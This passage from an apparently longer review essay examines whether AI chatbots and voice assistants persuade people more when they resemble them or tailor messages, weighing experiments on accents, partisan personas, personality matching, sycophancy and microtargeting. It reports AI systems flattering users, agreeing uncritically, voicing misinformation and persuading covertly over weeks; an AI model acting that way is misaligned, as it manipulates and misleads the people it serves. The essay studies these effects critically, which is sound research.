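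*Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) lists several later findings in the same direction. In one, drivers liked and trusted an in-car assistant more when its personality matched theirs, and less when it was mismatched. A seller who misjudges a customer's personality might therefore do worse than one who doesn't try to match it.

*Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth* (2023) reports a larger, preregistered experiment with more complicated results. A voice assistant gave 401 people misinformation about COVID-19. Extroverts liked an extroverted assistant, but introverts had no clear preference. People who felt that the voice resembled them found the assistant more attractive, and those who had customised it themselves also found it more credible. Automatic matching, however, could make people resist what the assistant told them, and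 as many as 38% of unvaccinated participants moved towards vaccination after hearing the misinformation. These results suggest that a more likeable voice is not always more persuasive.

The best-known experiment on accents is Dahlbäck, Wang and colleagues' *Similarity is More Important than Expertise* (2007). Forty-eight American and 48 Swedish students listened to English recommendations for sights in New York or Stockholm, spoken with an American or a Swedish accent. The sights were invented so that the same text could describe either city. The table shows how valuable the students found the information, on a scale from 1 to 10.

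| Listeners | American accent | Swedish accent |
|---|---|---|
| American | 6.69 | 6.08 |
| Swedish | 5.96 | 6.35 |

On average, the students rated the information half a point higher, a little under half a standard deviation, when the speaker shared their accent. They also liked the voice more, but mostly because the Americans preferred their own accent by 1.03 points, compared with 0.30 for the Swedes. Neither the speaker's gender nor the listener's made a difference.

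Dahlbäck and colleagues conclude that similarity overpowers expertise, and even that listeners saw speakers with their own accent as more knowledgeable. Their data support the narrower claim that listeners recognised local knowledge but still found a compatriot's tips more valuable. When asked how well the speaker knew the city, students rated Swedish speakers higher for Stockholm (7.86 against 7.14) and American speakers higher for New York (7.55 against 6.91, a difference that could be due to chance). Preferring a compatriot's tips may be sensible because, as the researchers suggest, a fellow Swede has a better idea of what Swedish visitors enjoy. It would be wrong to infer this from a synthetic voice's accent, since the voice has no nationality. The speakers in this experiment were real people, and the website presented them as fellow travellers.

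A local accent does not always improve users' ratings of a voice assistant. In *Impact of English Regional Accents on User Acceptance of Voice User Interfaces*, Niculescu, White and colleagues asked 64 Singaporeans to compare two virtual help desk assistants, one with a Singaporean accent and one with a British accent. They expected the local accent to improve ratings of qualities such as politeness and trustworthiness, but the results contradicted this. One possible reason is that accents also carry prestige. People may enjoy hearing their own accent from a fellow traveller but expect a help desk to use a more formal one.

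### Resembling a person and resembling the user

Many experiments on artificial faces and voices compare a more human version with a more mechanical one. A human-like voice is equally human-like for every user, so any effect it has does not depend on who is listening. The results are easy to confuse with similarity effects because a human-like voice is, in one sense, more like the user's.

Human-likeness affects how people feel about a system, but its effect on their decisions is less certain. The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports that people enjoy an assistant more when its voice is human-like, and that this enjoyment makes them perceive less risk and lowers their intention to stop using it. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people diagnosed themselves with the help of an AI symptom checker that had either a human-like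 or a machine-like voice. They rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy. They were much more likely to keep their first diagnosis when the AI confirmed it than when it disagreed, but this gap did not differ between the voices. Participants considered both voices fairly artificial, so a fully convincing one might have more influence.

Copying a listener's movements may persuade partly by making an agent seem human. In *Detecting digital chameleons*, Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) asked people to tell another person from a computer agent by movement alone. When the agent copied them, they did worse than chance, so they tended to mistake it for the human. An agent that nods when its listener nods may simply seem alive and attentive. To isolate the effect of resemblance, an experimenter would need a control agent that responded just as promptly but with different movements.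 Bailenson and Yee's control agent replayed movements that did not respond to the listener.

A cloned voice can be familiar to the user without resembling her own. A system could speak in the voice of her friend or a favourite actor, and *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) warns that designers might use a known voice to carry over its owner's personality and draw people into using a product against their interests. Such an effect would not depend on the voice's similarity to the user's.

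Existing technology can clone the user's own voice, the closest possible match. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) tested whether listeners could tell clones from real speakers and found that they did so poorly. It is hard to predict how persuasive a clone of the listener's own voice would be. *InnerSelf* (2025), which proposes using one for encouraging self-talk, cites evidence that people pay more attention to their own voice and remember information about themselves better. It also notes that many people dislike recordings of themselves, partly because the recorded voice sounds unfamiliar. A clone might therefore be both memorable and unpleasant. A partial blend, like the one used for the candidates' faces, might avoid the unpleasantness, but that is a guess.

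As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI is more persuasive when it speaks in a clone of the listener's own voice. A convincing experiment would play each listener the same script in a clone of her own voice and in a clone of the voice of a stranger with the same sex, age and accent, then record what she chose. The stranger's clone would control for synthesis quality and any general appeal of a human voice. Adding a close friend's voice would help separate the effect of resemblance from that of familiarity.

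## Does a chatbot persuade more when it shares the user's group, personality, style or opinions?

A text chatbot conveys its persona through what it writes, so researchers can't change the persona and keep every word the same, as they can with a face or a voice. They usually keep the chatbot's position the same and vary its apparent group, personality or style, or they vary whether it agrees with the user. In most of these experiments, people liked or trusted at least one kind of matched chatbot more, especially one that shared their opinions. There is much less evidence that matching changed their minds.

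### Writing like a member of the reader's party

The largest experiment used written messages instead of conversations. For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write short arguments for and against three political positions. It wrote some in the language of a partisan Democrat, some in that of a partisan Republican and some with no assigned role. A sample of 4,955 Democrats and Republicans read messages by GPT-4 or human experts, or read nothing, and then rated their support for each position on a 100-point scale.

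The table shows how many points more persuasive a message was when GPT-4 wrote it as a member of the reader's own party. Negative numbers mean it was less persuasive.

| The message argued that | Compared with the other party's language | Compared with no assigned role |
|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections are not rigged | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| Deportations are a good solution | 1.2 | 1.5 |
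| Deportations are not a good solution | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | 3.7 | −0.3 |

Messages written to sound like the reader's party were on average 1.2 points more persuasive than neutral ones when they argued for a position, and 1.3 points less persuasive when they argued against it. Neither difference was statistically significant. (The paper reports the second figure as positive because it measures support for the position, which messages against it are meant to lower.) Averaged over both directions, the matched messages were no more persuasive than neutral ones, and about 1 point more persuasive than messages written to sound like the other party.

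Two results in the table remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Matched messages did better than mismatched ones at arguing that elections are rigged and that vaccine mandates are a bad idea. In the vaccine case, the matched message was no better than the neutral one, so the whole gap came from readers resisting the mismatched message. Both exceptions, and the smaller gain on deportations, involve positions associated with the American right. This pattern is hard to interpret because GPT-4 wrote only three texts for each combination of role and position, and one or two unusually good or bad texts could have produced it.

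The readers may not have noticed any resemblance. They identified the intended party only 46% of the time, partly because Hackenburg and colleagues had told GPT-4 not to name a party or use obvious party labels. The researchers had also told it to choose arguments that a member of the party would find persuasive, so the experiment tailored the message as well as the persona. They suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what partisans believe, or stereotyped them in ways that readers found off-putting. A propagandist who openly claimed to belong to a party might be more persuasive.

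### Claiming a group openly

A later paper, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), did test open claims of party membership. In its experiment, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue that mattered to them and described their position on it. Each then had a short conversation with a chatbot that claimed to support either their own party or the other one. Whichever party it claimed to support, the chatbot could either agree or disagree with the participant.

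The chatbot's party made no detectable difference to people's positions. If sharing a party made the chatbot more persuasive, people should have moved further towards a disagreeing chatbot from their own party than towards one from the other party, and they should have hardened their views more after talking with an agreeing chatbot from their own party. Kim and colleagues do not report this effect directly, but they do compare the two surprising combinations of party and opinion with the two expected ones. Reversing the sign of that difference gives an average effect of −0.2 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval −1.3 to 0.9) for a chatbot from the person's own party rather than the other party.

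That result is precise, but the experiment made it hard for a matched persona to show an effect. People had chosen issues they cared about, and chatbots that disagreed with them did not detectably change their views compared with chatbots that agreed. If the arguments have almost no effect, a shared party has little to amplify. Agreeing chatbots also had little room to strengthen people's views, because people were rating a summary of their own opinion. If a shared party helped only the disagreeing chatbots, the estimate and its interval would both be twice as large, but there would still be no sign of a benefit.

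The combination of the chatbot's party and opinion did affect how people felt about the conversation. The table shows average differences from a chatbot that shared the user's party and opinion. Satisfaction is on a five-point scale.

| Chatbot's party | Chatbot's opinion | Satisfaction | Trust in AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | Agrees | −0.28 | −0.45 |
| Own | Disagrees | −0.80 | −0.50 |
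| Other | Disagrees | −0.71 | −0.26 |

Users' satisfaction depended more on whether the chatbot agreed with them than on whether it shared their party, and a shared party did not soften a disagreement. Trust in AI fell further when a chatbot from the user's own party disagreed than when one from the other party did. People may expect an ally to agree with them and become suspicious when it doesn't. A seller who claims to belong to the customer's group therefore takes a risk, because the claim raises expectations that the sales pitch may not meet.

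Nationality gave a similar result. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate either government surveillance or social media with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. They introduced it to some as the American "DiscoveryAI" and to others as the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Before the debate, people who were given the Chinese label trusted the model's intentions less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but thought it just as capable. The label had no detectable effect on how far participants' views shifted. The average shift was 10 points out of 100 towards the model's side.

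Everyone in the analysis could recall the model's name and country afterwards, so failure to notice the label can't explain the result. Liu and colleagues could rule out a difference between the labels of more than 0.28 standard deviations. That is nearly half the average effect of the debate (0.59), so a useful advantage for the American label remains possible. The label also described the company that made the model, which is a weaker resemblance to the user than if the chatbot itself claimed to be from the user's country.

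A label might reduce persuasion more when it suggests the speaker has an agenda. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that models are less persuasive when people see them as politically biased. A persona presented as a member of the user's party could avoid that suspicion, or it could confirm that the chatbot takes sides.

### Sharing the user's personality

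Experiments on personality have mostly varied extroversion, which is easy to express in text. For *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Maximilian Eder, Clemens Lechner and Maurice Jakesch recruited 1,000 people in the UK to discuss a motion with OpenAI's GPT-5 for three to five minutes, on a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich. They instructed the model to be either extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against the motion.

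Introverts rated the introverted model lower than extroverts did on trust, competence, warmth and satisfaction, the opposite of what similarity-attraction theory predicts. The extroverted model got similar ratings from both groups. Matching personality had no detectable effect on how persuasive people found the model or how far their opinions moved. The researchers suggest that introverts may find it tiring to keep a conversation going when the partner doesn't help. People may also have grown used to chatbots that are outgoing by default.

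Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), from Oxford, Yale and elsewhere, got more favourable results in the three experiments reported in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*. Participants knew they were chatting with an AI. After talking with two versions of it, they rated from −2 to 2 how similar, close and understood they felt.

In the first experiment, 89 people talked with an anxious persona and a calm one. Overall they much preferred the calm one (0.61 against −0.20), but the more anxious they were, the warmer they felt towards the anxious persona (a modest correlation of 0.30). This doesn't show that even the most anxious people preferred the anxious persona to the calm one. People also wrote more negative messages to the anxious persona, and anxious people did so most. A chatbot that imitates an anxious user's state might make the user feel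 understood while keeping the conversation gloomy.

In the second experiment, with 97 people, extroverts felt closer to an extroverted persona, but introverts did not feel closer to an introverted one. The earlier experiment with a voice assistant that gave COVID-19 misinformation found the same pattern. Among these studies, only Nass and Lee's 2001 experiments with synthetic voices found that introverts preferred an introverted speaker.

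In their third experiment, Castiello and colleagues measured the personalities of 100 people on five dimensions and gave each person one persona with the same profile and one with the exact reverse. People felt closer to the matching persona by 0.57 standard deviations, and 64% preferred it. However, the matching persona also wrote more positive and fewer negative messages, which reflected the personalities of the people in the sample. The reverse of an agreeable person is a disagreeable one, whom most people would like less whatever their own personality. Agreeable participants preferred their own profile more strongly, as expected if people were responding to pleasantness. Adding a pleasant persona that was otherwise unlike the user would help separate the effects of similarity and pleasantness.

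None of the three experiments measured persuasion. Together with the GPT-5 results, they suggest that a matched personality can sometimes make a chatbot more likeable, but they provide no evidence that it makes the chatbot's arguments more effective.

### Copying the user's writing style

People in conversation tend to adopt each other's words and sentence patterns, which linguists call linguistic alignment. A chatbot can be made to do this, but copying the user's words limits its word choice.

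For a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Why Are You Arguing With Me?*, McMahon (2026) had 20 people debate a chatbot on six everyday questions, such as whether 21 should be the legal driving age worldwide. In three debates the chatbot imitated the person's style, and in the other three it wrote as differently from them as it could. People moved 7.2 points out of 100 towards the mismatched chatbot's position and 5.7 towards the matched one's. With so few people, chance could easily produce this difference (p = 0.97).

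Trust, by contrast, was higher for the matched chatbot, averaging 3.1 out of 5 compared with 2.8 for the mismatched one, but this difference was not significant either. People found the matched chatbot's arguments easier to understand and the conversations less demanding. These two differences would be significant on their own, but McMahon tested eleven differences without correcting for the number of tests.

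To make the mismatched chatbot sound natural, McMahon let it take on the role of an analyst or a policy adviser, so it may also have seemed more expert, an advantage unrelated to style. The matched chatbot repeated about twice as much of the user's vocabulary, which probably made its arguments thinner. The thesis therefore provides no real evidence that a mismatched style persuades better. It does suggest that if a company copies its customers' style too closely, its chatbot might be pleasant to talk to but make arguments with little substance.

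### Simulated people

Some researchers replace human participants with language models, which makes it cheap to test many combinations of personas. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology, Roy (2025) had one model try to convince another, with personas that shared 0%, 50% or 90% of their attributes. Roy measured persuasion by comparing the second model's answers before and after it received the arguments.

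Such simulations are weak evidence about people. Models learn from text in which people say they trust those like themselves, so a model playing a sceptical farmer may respond well to a farmer persona because it is reproducing that pattern. A real farmer might be bored, suspicious or amused by a chatbot that claims to be a farmer. Roy's measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, also captures the size of a change in beliefs but not its direction, so on its own it can't distinguish a sceptic who was persuaded from one who became more sceptical. Simulations may be useful for choosing which personas to test on people, but not as a substitute for those tests.

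### Agreeing with the user

Matching the user's opinions has the clearest effect on how people judge a chatbot. In the experiment with GPT-5, people rated the model as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it argued for the side they already favoured. The researchers report comparisons with personality matching for three ratings (trust, competence and satisfaction), and the link with opinions was significantly stronger for all three.

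Yet people's opinions moved further towards the model when it disagreed with them. The overall average shift towards the model's side was 0.2 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The paper's confidence intervals for the extra shift among people who disagreed with the model do not fit its estimates, so it is hard to know how precise those estimates are.

People who already agree with the chatbot may move less because they have less room to move, rather than because agreement fails to persuade. The researchers doubt this, since only 3% of participants were at the end of the scale, but people can be short of room before they reach the end. Someone who starts at 1 can move only 1 point further in the same direction, but 3 points in the other. She has probably also heard most of the arguments on her own side.

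Another explanation is regression to the mean. Answers vary partly by chance, so people with unusually high or low scores tend to score a little closer to the average the next time. Suppose that, without any conversation, people's second answers would be a tenth closer to an average of 0 (an invented but plausible figure). Someone who first scored 1 would then score 0.9. If she had talked with a model that disagreed with her, this drop would look like 0.1 points of persuasion, but if the model had agreed with her, it would look like 0.1 points of movement away from the model's view. The disagreeing model would seem 0.2 points more persuasive even though neither had changed her mind, a difference as large as the average shift in the whole experiment.

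Regression to the mean can't explain that average shift, because the researchers chose at random which side the model argued for, so the drift in the two directions roughly cancels out. But it does affect any comparison between agreeing and disagreeing models. The experiment didn't include the usual remedy, a control group that answers the questions twice without discussing the topic in between, so we can't tell whether the agreeing model strengthened people's views, weakened them or left them unchanged.

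Later researchers have included such a group. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes an experiment with 616 participants on spoken conversations about feminism. Some participants talked with a model that argued for a fixed position, others talked with one that took no side, and a control group only recorded a short statement of their own views. This design separates the effects of the model's arguments, of having a conversation, and of thinking about the topic.

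Neither the GPT-5 experiment nor the one on party membership tested whether a chatbot can win a user's trust by agreeing with her about one thing and then change her mind about another. In both, the chatbot discussed only the topic on which it agreed or disagreed with her, a more basic problem that even a perfect control group would not fix. A chatbot that already agrees with the user about taxes has nothing to persuade her of on taxes, so a seller or campaigner would use agreement on one topic to persuade her on another. The sales agent, for example, might agree with the customer that modern appliances are irritating before recommending the warranty.

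### Sycophancy as unplanned matching

A chatbot can match the user's opinions even if nobody designed a persona to do so. Developers commonly train chatbots on human feedback. They collect people's ratings of different answers and adjust the model to produce answers that would score higher. If the raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. This is called sycophancy, and the developers may not have wanted it.

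A sycophantic chatbot needs some idea of the user's opinions, which she often reveals without being asked. ChatGPT can store what she tells it and also infer her background from her wording and interests, according to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025). When the researchers gave it the profiles of different American voters, it used words such as "economy" and "local" more often in answers to those with Republican views, and "democracy" and "global" more often in answers to those with Democratic views. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models often become more sycophantic when they have more context from earlier interactions. A chatbot's opinions may therefore become more like a user's the longer she uses it.

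Sycophancy includes more than opinion matching. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides it into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Only uncritical agreement makes the chatbot resemble the user. Flattery, such as calling a user's question brilliant, may please her even if she and the chatbot have nothing in common. Experiments that compare a sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary one usually change several of these traits at once, so they can't show how much of the appeal comes from similarity.

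An ordinary chatbot is also a questionable neutral baseline. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an unmodified model with two sycophantic personas and one instructed to be objective. People rated the objective persona lowest for respect, at 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. The unmodified model and the sycophantic personas did not differ significantly in ratings for respect, satisfaction or trust. If ordinary chatbots already agree with users a good deal, an experiment that uses one as its neutral persona will underestimate the effect of matching opinions.

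*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) compares a sycophantic AI with one told to remain impartial and, in two of its studies, also with one told to challenge the user. These correspond to matched, neutral and mismatched personas. All three had the same instructions on tone, which makes it easier to attribute a difference to agreement itself.

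### Liking now and persuasion later

A chatbot that people like could influence them over months of use, even if it does not persuade them immediately. They might talk with it more often, giving it more chances to persuade them. They might also come to trust it enough to take its advice without checking it.

The evidence on the first possibility is mixed. In the GPT-5 experiment, people who favoured the motion exchanged more messages with a model that also favoured it, but *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* found that conversations with sycophantic personas were no longer than those with the objective one. Both studies measured single sessions, not whether people return the next day. If sycophantic AI makes talking to other people feel like more effort, as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports, users may gradually turn to the chatbot for conversations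 they would otherwise have with friends.

More conversations with a chatbot don't necessarily persuade people more. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved people's views by 0.36. The chatbot had no matched persona, so the experiment doesn't test whether resemblance would have helped. But even if a better-liked chatbot had raised the subject twice as often, and each attempt had counted equally, the effect would still have been about a fifth as large as that of one open conversation.

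Trust could be more important, because a user who trusts a chatbot may give more weight to an open recommendation. So far, trust has not predicted persuasion well in short conversations. People trusted the supposedly Chinese model less than the American one, but it persuaded them about as well. In McMahon's debates, people who trusted the matched chatbot more moved less towards its position, though that result comes from only 20 people. Trust may matter more when users can't evaluate the arguments themselves, such as when they ask which insurance policy to buy, than in a debate about driving ages.

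A chatbot that agrees with users might also affect them in a way that an opinion scale misses. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier findings that sycophantic models make people more confident in what they already believe. After months of agreement, a user could give the same answer as before but be much harder to persuade otherwise. That would benefit a company whose customers already prefer its products.

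An experiment on these delayed effects would need to give people either a matched or a neutral chatbot for several weeks, during which neither chatbot would try to persuade them. Both chatbots would then openly make the same recommendation on a subject they had not discussed with the users, and the researchers would record how many people in each group followed it.

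## How much does tailoring the message add, compared with other causes of persuasion?

Researchers have tested message tailoring on far more people than persona tailoring. In the largest set of experiments, giving an AI information about the user increased attitude change by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Several other changes to the AI added two to four points. Researchers have reported bigger gains from tailoring in smaller trials, but most of those trials either asked people to rate a message or compared a matched message with a mismatched one.

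### Advertisements matched to personality

Some of the first trials with language models tested advertisements tailored to the reader's personality. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* describes seven experiments with 1,788 people. In most of them, an OpenAI model wrote versions of an advertisement or appeal for people with different traits or values. The prompts could be as simple as a request for an iPhone advertisement for an extroverted and enthusiastic person. Of the 33 effects the researchers tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Matching extroversion and openness to new experiences gave the most consistent results, while matching agreeableness never had a significant effect.

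As the researchers acknowledge, most of these experiments could not show whether matching made a message more persuasive or mismatching made it less so. Their last experiment therefore compared tailored advertisements with generic ones. They recruited 297 people whose personalities they had already measured, and had ChatGPT write advertisements for each person's most distinctive trait. Participants said how much they would pay for each product but did not have to buy anything. Those who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than those who first saw a generic one, though the confidence interval ran from almost nothing to about twice that amount. For Nike sneakers, the difference was $5 and could be due to chance.

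In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) asked people in the UK to rate the persuasiveness of political advertisements from Facebook on a five-point scale. They estimated how well each advertisement suited people who are open to new experiences, and compared this with the reader's own openness. With the original advertisements, each standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 points. When ChatGPT rewrote the advertisements for more or less open readers, the drop was 0.03 points. With the older GPT-3 it was 0.01, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

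Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects add up, and calculate that a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000 than a typical mismatch. However, their simulation counts a person as persuaded if she rates the advertisement above the middle of the scale. She could give that rating without changing her mind about the issue or changing her vote.

Personality matching has also worked for some topics and failed for others. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) asked 189 Chinese adults to compare messages that GPT-4 had written to promote a flu vaccine or a smartwatch. Each pair had one version for people high in a trait (openness or conscientiousness) and one for people low in it. Matching worked in only one of the four combinations of trait and product. Conscientious people favoured the vaccine message written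 for them more than others did, by about 0.7 standard deviations.

The smartwatch messages may explain why the other combinations failed. GPT-4 had changed the reasons for buying the watch as well as the style. It told open people that the watch was a work of art and an extension of their individuality, but told less open people that it could handle calls, payments and health data. On average, participants preferred the practical version. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 to mention the same core features in both versions, and matching effects then appeared across several traits and topics. A third experiment found that some styles, such as an extroverted style for a music festival, suit the topic regardless of who is reading.

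Holding the content constant would be sensible in tests of personas too. But participants in the first two experiments only compared versions written for opposite personalities, so we can't tell from their answers whether either version would have worked better than an ordinary advertisement.

### Political messages matched to demographics

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured people's support for a policy instead of their opinion of the message. In their study, 8,587 Americans first gave details such as their age, occupation, religion and party. Most then read a 200-word argument that GPT-4 had tailored to between one and nine of those details. Hackenburg and Margetts call this microtargeting, although GPT-4 wrote a new message for each reader. The other participants either read a message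 tailored to incorrect details or were in one of two baseline groups, which read an untailored message or nothing.

The table shows how far each kind of message raised support for the position it argued for, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

| Issue | Correct details | Incorrect details | Untailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
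| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, correctly tailored messages were 1.4 points less persuasive than untailored ones, a difference that could be due to chance. On China and NATO, they were significantly less persuasive. Each extra detail about the reader added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The measured effect of tailoring also depends heavily on the baseline. On NATO, messages tailored with correct details were 4.7 points more persuasive than those tailored with incorrect details, but 2.8 points less persuasive than messages GPT-4 wrote without any information about the reader.

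Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged or stereotyped its readers, as it may also have done in the partisan role-play experiment. More generally, tailoring helps only if people respond differently to the same argument. Suppose one argument moves everyone 6 points, while another moves parents 7 points and everyone else 3 (all invented figures). If a third of the audience are parents, giving only them the second argument raises the average from 6 to 6.33. If the model also gives it to one in six non-parents by mistake, the average falls back to 6. An untailored model avoids that risk by giving everyone the argument with the broadest appeal.

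This trial tested one model with one style of prompt, and the researchers, Hackenburg and Margetts, agree with their critics in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that it does not show that tailoring is ineffective. But another team, Argyle, Busby and colleagues, found similar results in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). In their two studies of controversial American issues, neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

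### What 81% higher odds means

A debate experiment appeared to show a much larger gain from tailoring. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans hold short text debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued for a randomly chosen side against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details to choose more convincing arguments.

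In the study's main comparison, people who debated GPT-4 when it had access to their details had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without such access (the preprint gave 81.7%). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 81.2% higher odds doesn't mean an 81.2% higher probability.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of people would end up agreeing with a human opponent. The odds of agreement are then 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, which is a probability of about 44% (0.78 / 1.78). Applying the 81.2% directly to the probability would wrongly give 54%. The experiment's 95% confidence interval runs from 26.0% to 160.7% higher odds, so with the same starting point the true probability could be anywhere from 35% to 53%.

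Salvi and colleagues also express the result as a percentage. When the tailored GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. In a simpler analysis, the tailored GPT-4 moved people 0.36 points further on a five-point scale than a human did.

These figures combine the effect of tailoring with the effect of replacing a human with an AI, because one group faced a human who knew nothing about them and the other faced an AI that knew six facts about them. Comparing GPT-4 with and without those facts isolates the effect of tailoring. The odds of agreement were 48.7% higher with the facts, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. If 30% of people would agree with the untailored GPT-4, about 39% would agree with the tailored one, but the true figure could be as low as 29% or as high as 49%.

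The original article reported a statistically significant difference between tailored and untailored GPT-4 (p = 0.04), but the p-value was miscalculated. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct value as 0.07 and withdraws the claim that tailored GPT-4 strongly outperforms the untailored version. The best estimate is still that tailoring has a sizeable benefit, but the experiment was too small to rule out no benefit.

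Yazan and colleagues describe a similar reversal in research by Lin and colleagues on chatbots and political preferences. Three experiments without an untailored comparison group suggested that tailoring was the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included such a group and found no significant difference.

### Tailoring beside other causes

The most precise estimate comes from three experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In these experiments, 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and its information about the user, so we can compare their effects on the same 100-point scale.

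| Change to the AI | Extra attitude change (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving it information about the user | 0.43 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a short text | 2.94 to 3.60 |
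| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring. In the simplest, they gave the model the user's initial rating and her explanation of it. In the other two, they also used nine demographic and political details, either to train the model on earlier conversations or to select its replies. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The 95% interval for the average gain is 0.22 to 0.64 points, so tailoring probably does help, but the gain is only about a twentieth of the 8.5 points from untailored conversations.

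Two rows in the table concern reply selection. The researchers trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This is a form of post-training, the adjustments developers make to a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. The two versions of GPT-4o in the last row were thought to be the same size, so post-training probably explains the gap between them. OpenAI has not published the details, and the figure for computing power is a trend across models that also differ in other ways. Neither uncertainty is likely to raise tailoring's rank by much.

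Much of the variation in persuasiveness between models and instructions was associated with the number of factual claims they produced. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points of extra attitude change, so the average benefit of tailoring would be similar to that of one or two more claims. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Inaccuracy itself didn't seem to help, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

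Two strategies that focus on the listener did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: moral reframing (arguing from the listener's values) and deep canvassing (asking about their experiences and listening without judgement).

Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive, though. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, the instruction made almost no difference overall. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect on support from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, and raised Claude Sonnet 4's only from 18.5 to 19.2. Some models may already use as many facts as they can without being told, or may use facts badly when told to use more.

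### Beating expert humans with volume

The amount of information also appears to explain how AI systems can be more persuasive than skilled humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants discussed policy by text with a person or an AI, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Although the debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further.

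The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded people, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Coaching did not detectably improve their results, and the AI systems still led by 4.1 points.

The AI systems' lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6) when the researchers made the AI reply at a human debater's length and pace. The restricted versions averaged 55 words per reply and waited about 92 seconds before replying, compared with the usual 294 words in under a second. The number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12, and participants rated the arguments much weaker and reported learning much less.

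The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show why a large number of claims persuades people. Each claim might add a little, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case, which would make the number of claims a peripheral cue. More claims might also give a person more chances to meet one that appeals to her. An AI that makes 37 claims would then have less need to know in advance which one will appeal to her, which could help explain why personal data adds so little.

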